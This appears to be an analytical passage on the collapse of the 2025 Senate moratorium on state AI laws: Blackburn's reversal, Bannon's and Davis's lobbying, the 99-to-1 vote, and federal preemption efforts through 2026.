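Blackburn confirmed it in a statement at 8 p.m., calling Cruz's provision "not acceptable" and warning that it could let Big Tech exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". On Sunday she had spoken of kids, creators and "other vulnerable individuals". The new wording matched Davis's argument more closely, though he was not the first conservative to complain about Big Tech. An hour after the statement, she and Cantwell filed the strike amendment.

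Much of this timeline comes from Bannon and Davis, who had a strong incentive to overstate their own roles, but some outside evidence supports it. The lobbyist's text shows when the first doubts arose, and Blackburn confirmed Bannon's announcement two hours after he made it. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks and was also pleased to see the moratorium fail, told Nguyen that it "basically went down the way" the two men described. On 11 July The Verge added the denial from Blackburn's office and corrected an earlier statement that Davis was Trump's lawyer.

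### The statement Trump never made

A public endorsement from Trump could still have saved the moratorium. He had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend, and Cruz said that the president had called it "a terrific agreement", but Trump had not said so in public.

The groups supporting the moratorium hoped that Trump would endorse it, because few Republican senators wanted to oppose him. Thierer told Nguyen that many Republicans "live in fear of being primaried" for resisting Trump's priorities. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was a recent example. Nguyen wrote that Trump had just pushed him into retirement after he criticised the budget bill. An endorsement would also have meant that Davis and Bannon were asking *War Room*'s viewers to defy the president.

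So Davis asked the White House to keep quiet. He told the AP that he had texted Trump directly, advising him to stay neutral. He told Nguyen that he had asked "the key people in the Trump administration" not to support the provision, and she reported that he made calls to the White House during the evening. Transformer wrote that he claimed to have spoken to Trump. These accounts could all be true, but Davis is the source for each of them.

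When he described his message to Nguyen, Davis said, "Why the hell do we want to give them 10 years of AI amnesty?" By then, the text before the Senate had shortened the moratorium from ten years to five.

Davis said that Trump was under significant pressure from the other side, and named Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. The only account on record of what the three said to Trump in private is Cruz's, of the "terrific agreement". Lutnick had written publicly that the moratorium would let American companies develop technology "without interference from anti-innovation politicians".

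Late on Monday, a rumour spread that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m. No statement came at 1 a.m. or 2 a.m., and by 3 a.m. it was becoming clear that he would not step in. Axios reported that week that Trump "never said anything specific" about the ban.

Davis had asked for this, but Trump was not necessarily taking his advice, since he had his own reasons to stay out. He wanted the whole bill passed by 4 July, and Greene had threatened to vote against it in the House if the moratorium stayed in. A public endorsement would have tied him to a small provision that might lose him votes on a very large bill. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, he would also have risked backing the losing side. The 1 a.m. statement may also have been no more than a hope among lobbyists.

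Cruz rose to speak about AI at 4:04 a.m., and voting on the strike amendment began five minutes later, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Senate schedule*. The result came at 4:24. When the AP later asked for Sacks's response, the White House replied that Trump was "fully supportive of the Senate-passed version" of the bill.

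## Why Blackburn withdrew and what the 99 to 1 vote showed

Blackburn gave two reasons on Monday evening for leaving the deal. She called the wording "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She also said that until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

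Congress's failure to act cannot explain why Blackburn changed her mind. She had raised it in May, and on Sunday she still agreed to a deal that blocked the states without any federal law in place. So either she learned something about the wording overnight, or someone made the deal harder for her to defend.

Axios asked Blackburn's office whether she was negotiating further changes to the text. A spokesperson said Blackburn now wanted the whole provision out of the bill. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove it, but the Senate voted instead on one that Blackburn sponsored and Cantwell cosponsored.

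Blackburn defended the amendment on the Senate floor that night. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She listed bills that Congress had failed to pass, including the NO FAKES Act, her proposed federal ban on unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. She said the states had passed such laws and were the ones protecting children and entertainers.

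Blackburn (2025) expanded on this a week later in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators*. She argued that states can respond quickly to a new technology and that Congress can later pick the best of their approaches for a national standard. One of her examples was a North Dakota law against stalking people with AI-powered robots and drones. The essay describes the moratorium as a ten-year ban and leaves out her own agreement to a five-year one.

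On the Tuesday of the vote, Blackburn said only that there were "problems with the language" of the compromise (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). This is weak evidence about her motives, because a senator who had given in to pressure would probably have blamed the language too.

### Who or what changed her mind

Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists, most of them in Washington and counting votes, told Nguyen that the moratorium's collapse was "entirely due to the influence of Bannon and Davis". They could see which senators were changing position and when, but they knew much less about what was happening in Blackburn's office. Even the Republican aide who spoke to reporters that evening was wrong about her position.

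Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute backed the two men's version, but he sent Nguyen a link to the latest episode of Bannon's show rather than giving a separate account.

Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to back out. As Nguyen reported it, Cook did not dispute that the phone call took place, and her denial did not cover Davis. The denial is also compatible with Bannon's version of the call, since his offer of support could have made it easier for Blackburn to withdraw even if it was not her reason for doing so.

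Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer, put more weight on the Institute for Law & AI's Sunday night analysis, which concluded that the exemptions would probably fail. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Hashim thought Blackburn might not have changed her mind without campaigning by Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, though he also listed Bannon's and Davis's calls among the efforts that "prevailed".

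The groups' statements from that day support part of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned of a loophole that left many child-safety laws, "even the ELVIS Act", under the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. This argument was well suited to a senator from Tennessee who had just told the public she had saved that law. But the statements show only that the groups were making the argument, and Hashim does not say how it reached her.

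Cobun Zweifel-Keegan wrote in IAPP's *A view from DC* that the letter from 130 organisations about the burden clause appeared to have sparked Blackburn's reversal, and continued: "When Cruz wouldn't remove the language, Blackburn walked." The other accounts do not mention this refusal, and Zweifel-Keegan does not name a source for it. A refusal would explain why Blackburn's office was no longer interested in further edits by Monday evening, since she would already have asked for the one that mattered. Cruz had a reason to refuse, because without the clause states could have written AI rules into child-safety or likeness laws as they pleased.

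Other reporters described a broader backlash. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* attributed Blackburn's withdrawal to an outcry from child-safety advocates, Republican governors and many House Republicans. Axios wrote of a "flood of opposition" that also included attorneys general, unions and religious organisations. Much of this opposition was weeks old and had not stopped her from making the deal, but it helps explain why the deal was so hard to defend once its flaws were public.

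Cruz blamed "outside interests". Brown and O'Brien reported that he named China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader, "transgender groups" and left-wing groups, but not the Republican governors and attorneys general who had opposed him. Blackburn was unlikely to drop a deal because Newsom disliked it. If Cruz meant the advocacy groups behind the Monday letter, he was describing much the same events as Hashim, but less sympathetically.

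According to a Politico report that Transformer relayed, Blackburn agreed to the deal partly because she thought it would help the Kids Online Safety Act, which needed the support of Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman. Her Sunday statement, in which she looked forward to passing that bill with him, fits the report. By withdrawing, she therefore put at risk a bill she had wanted for years. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that committee leaders were frustrated with her, and that her bills were much less likely to advance that term unless relations improved.

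The flaw in the text is the best supported explanation for why Blackburn turned against the deal. It was new information, it concerned the laws she cared about most, and it reached Washington between her two decisions. It explains less well why she acted so quickly, despite such serious drawbacks, when she could have spent the night arguing over a clause. An angry conservative audience, and an offer of protection from the man who broadcast to it, would have made a quick exit more attractive.

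### The fourth Republican

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and Democrats and allied independents held 47. An amendment to remove the moratorium needed a simple majority and would fail on a tie. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul brought the votes against the moratorium to 49, and Blackburn brought them to 50. Vice President JD Vance could have broken a tie in the amendment's favour, but he was a leading advocate of light AI regulation.

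Three Democratic amendments, on school vouchers, aviation safety and the budget office's funding, failed in 50 to 50 ties that night, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025).

Susan Collins of Maine, one of the more moderate Republicans, then signed on to the strike amendment. That gave it 51 supporters, and Nguyen judged that the moratorium was "probably dead". At about 10 p.m. Cruz was still hopeful, since he needed to win back only one of the four Republicans, and he told a Punchbowl reporter that "the night is young".

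Nguyen's count leaves out Ron Johnson, who had also opposed the moratorium in June. If Johnson had stuck to that position, Blackburn's vote would have been enough without Collins's.

Cruz later said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, but the vote would probably have been closer than that. If Blackburn had sided with Cruz and Collins had opposed him, the amendment to strike the moratorium would have tied and failed, but it would have passed if Johnson had opposed him too. Collins might not have opposed him if Blackburn had kept to the deal, so Cruz may well have been right that he would have won, though with at most a vote or two to spare.

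### Why 99 to 1 does not measure opposition

Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, although he had written the Senate version, negotiated to save it and defended the compromise on the floor minutes earlier. His vote did not mean he opposed the moratorium, and other Republicans who voted the same way may also have supported it.

Once 51 senators had committed to removing the moratorium, a vote to keep it could not save it and would only let a future opponent say that the senator had sided with Big Tech against children. A Republican who liked the provision therefore had good reason to vote against it.

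Neil Chilson, who had supported the compromise and argued that its exemptions were stronger, wrote afterwards that party leaders had arranged the result. He said Blackburn's reversal had thrown the Republicans into chaos, and the leaders wanted to reunite them before the final vote on Trump's bill. According to Chilson, they intended a vote of 100 to 0, which would let everyone save face and make clear that the tally was not a real count of where senators stood. He called the outcome a "really close win" for the moratorium's opponents.

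Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but other evidence supports him. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* cites a report in The Hill that Cruz told the Senate "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* quotes Politico's description of Cruz as "visibly frustrated" while he urged senators to remove the provision.

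The leaders also had no votes to spare on the main bill. It passed shortly after noon by 51 to 50, with Collins, Paul and Thom Tillis against and Vance breaking the tie. Two days later the House approved the Senate's version by 218 to 214, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, for Now* records. Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against a bill that contained the moratorium. If she and one other Republican had voted no, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed.

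Nguyen called the vote "a blatant demonstration of MAGA political capital" because Bannon and Davis needed only four Republicans and got 52, including Cruz. But she treats the other 48 Republican votes as if each had to be won, when most of those senators had apparently been ready to pass the compromise that morning.

Her reading still has some merit. The leaders could have let their members split, as they did on several other amendments that night. Instead they put nearly the whole party on record against a provision that the White House's AI adviser and many large companies wanted. That suggests they thought a vote for the moratorium would be awkward to explain to Republican voters. It does not show whether *War Room*, the governors or the parents' groups had made it awkward.

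Hashim considered the vote a victory for opponents of the tech industry, not for people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. He bet that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws on extreme risks, such as California's failed SB 1047. The compromise is good evidence for this, because Blackburn was willing to suspend those laws for five years as long as she could protect children and artists.

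Tillis's vote to keep the moratorium is hard to interpret. He may have supported it. He said his retirement gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", and he no longer had to fear primary voters. But he also opposed the budget bill, mainly over its cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, so he may have been happy to leave in a provision that could lose it votes in the House.

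Some observers thought Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle. But the Senate's log shows that shortly before 2 a.m. he joined every other Republican in trying to waive a budget rule so that an amendment on teachers' taxes could go ahead. That was a procedural vote, so the theory could still hold for votes on the amendments themselves. Chilson's explanation was that Tillis had not really been involved in the AI dispute and spoiled a vote that was supposed to be unanimous.

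### Blackburn's condition and the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Blackburn had said that federal protections must come before any block on state laws. In March 2026 she published a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined the two. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the bill as a way to turn Trump's December 2025 executive order into law. In her statement, she borrowed Davis's label when she praised the president for seeking federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty".

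The draft contains the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act. It would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and would let people harmed by defective AI systems sue the companies that built them. It would also end online platforms' immunity under Section 230, and training an AI model on copyrighted work without permission would no longer count as fair use. Outside auditors would check AI systems for political bias.

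These provisions closely match Davis's "four Cs", and he endorsed the bill. In a statement from the Article III Project, he said that it "delivers exactly what President Trump directed" and that Blackburn had worked "in coordination with AI and Crypto Czar David Sacks". Nine months earlier, Davis had named Sacks among the people pressing Trump to support the moratorium. Davis is the only source here for Sacks's part in the draft, but later reports confirm that Blackburn was negotiating with the White House.

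Blackburn's draft would override much less state law than the moratorium would have. According to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, it does not preempt any generally applicable law, and some of its titles have their own preemption clauses. The draft therefore has no single ban on state AI laws, and whether a state law survived would depend on its subject. A state AI law outside those clauses would apparently stand unless it conflicted with the federal rules. The White House's own framework, published two days after the draft, instead proposed broad preemption of state AI laws with a list of exceptions.

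Blackburn's draft is therefore consistent with what she said in 2025. She had asked for "federally preemptive legislation" and had never opposed preemption as such. The main gap is online privacy legislation, which was part of her condition. Her office's summary of the draft lists protections for children's data but no general privacy law.

A harder test came in the summer of 2026. By June she was working with the White House on a smaller package, in which the White House would support her child-safety and likeness bills in return for preemption of some state AI laws. This resembled her 2025 bargain with Cruz, with the important improvement that the package would have enacted preemption and the Kids Online Safety Act together. In 2025 she would have given up state laws at once and hoped for the Act later.

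The dispute was over how much state law she would give up. Blackburn said the preemption covered only matters related to the child-safety bills, according to Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026). But sources told Mitchell that White House staff had briefed advocates on a broader proposal that would override all state social media protections for children and state laws protecting minors from chatbots. A White House official said the administration had no position on those proposals.

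If the final text had gone that far, Blackburn would have traded away the kind of state protections she had withdrawn from the Cruz deal to save. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that broad preemption would "preempt far more than what you protect". Cantwell, her partner on the strike amendment, also opposed the trade. She said of child safety in Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), "Certainly we don't need to tie it to bad AI policy."

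Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the White House was itself divided over how much state law to preempt. At the end of June the House passed its own child-safety package, which left state AI laws alone and let states adopt stricter protections for children, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. On 5 August the Kids Online Safety Act cleared Cruz's committee by voice vote. The bill still had to pass the full Senate, but Blackburn's reversal had not ruined its prospects for the whole term, as Zweifel-Keegan had feared it would.

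### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law that overrides state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the administration has tried to discourage them by other means. Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money, much as Cruz had tried to do by statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to do this.

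Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. States can therefore weaken their laws under pressure without a federal statute, even if the legal theory behind it is doubtful.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe AI models and would also override state AI laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act from Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable laws and protections for minors in place. In November Trahan proposed also letting any state law stand if it was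 more protective than the federal one.

Trahan's approach has better prospects in the next Congress because Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Blackburn will not vote on it, because she is leaving the Senate after winning Tennessee's gubernatorial election in November (Knox, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn wins Tennessee gubernatorial race*). As governor, she will be able to sign or veto state AI bills.
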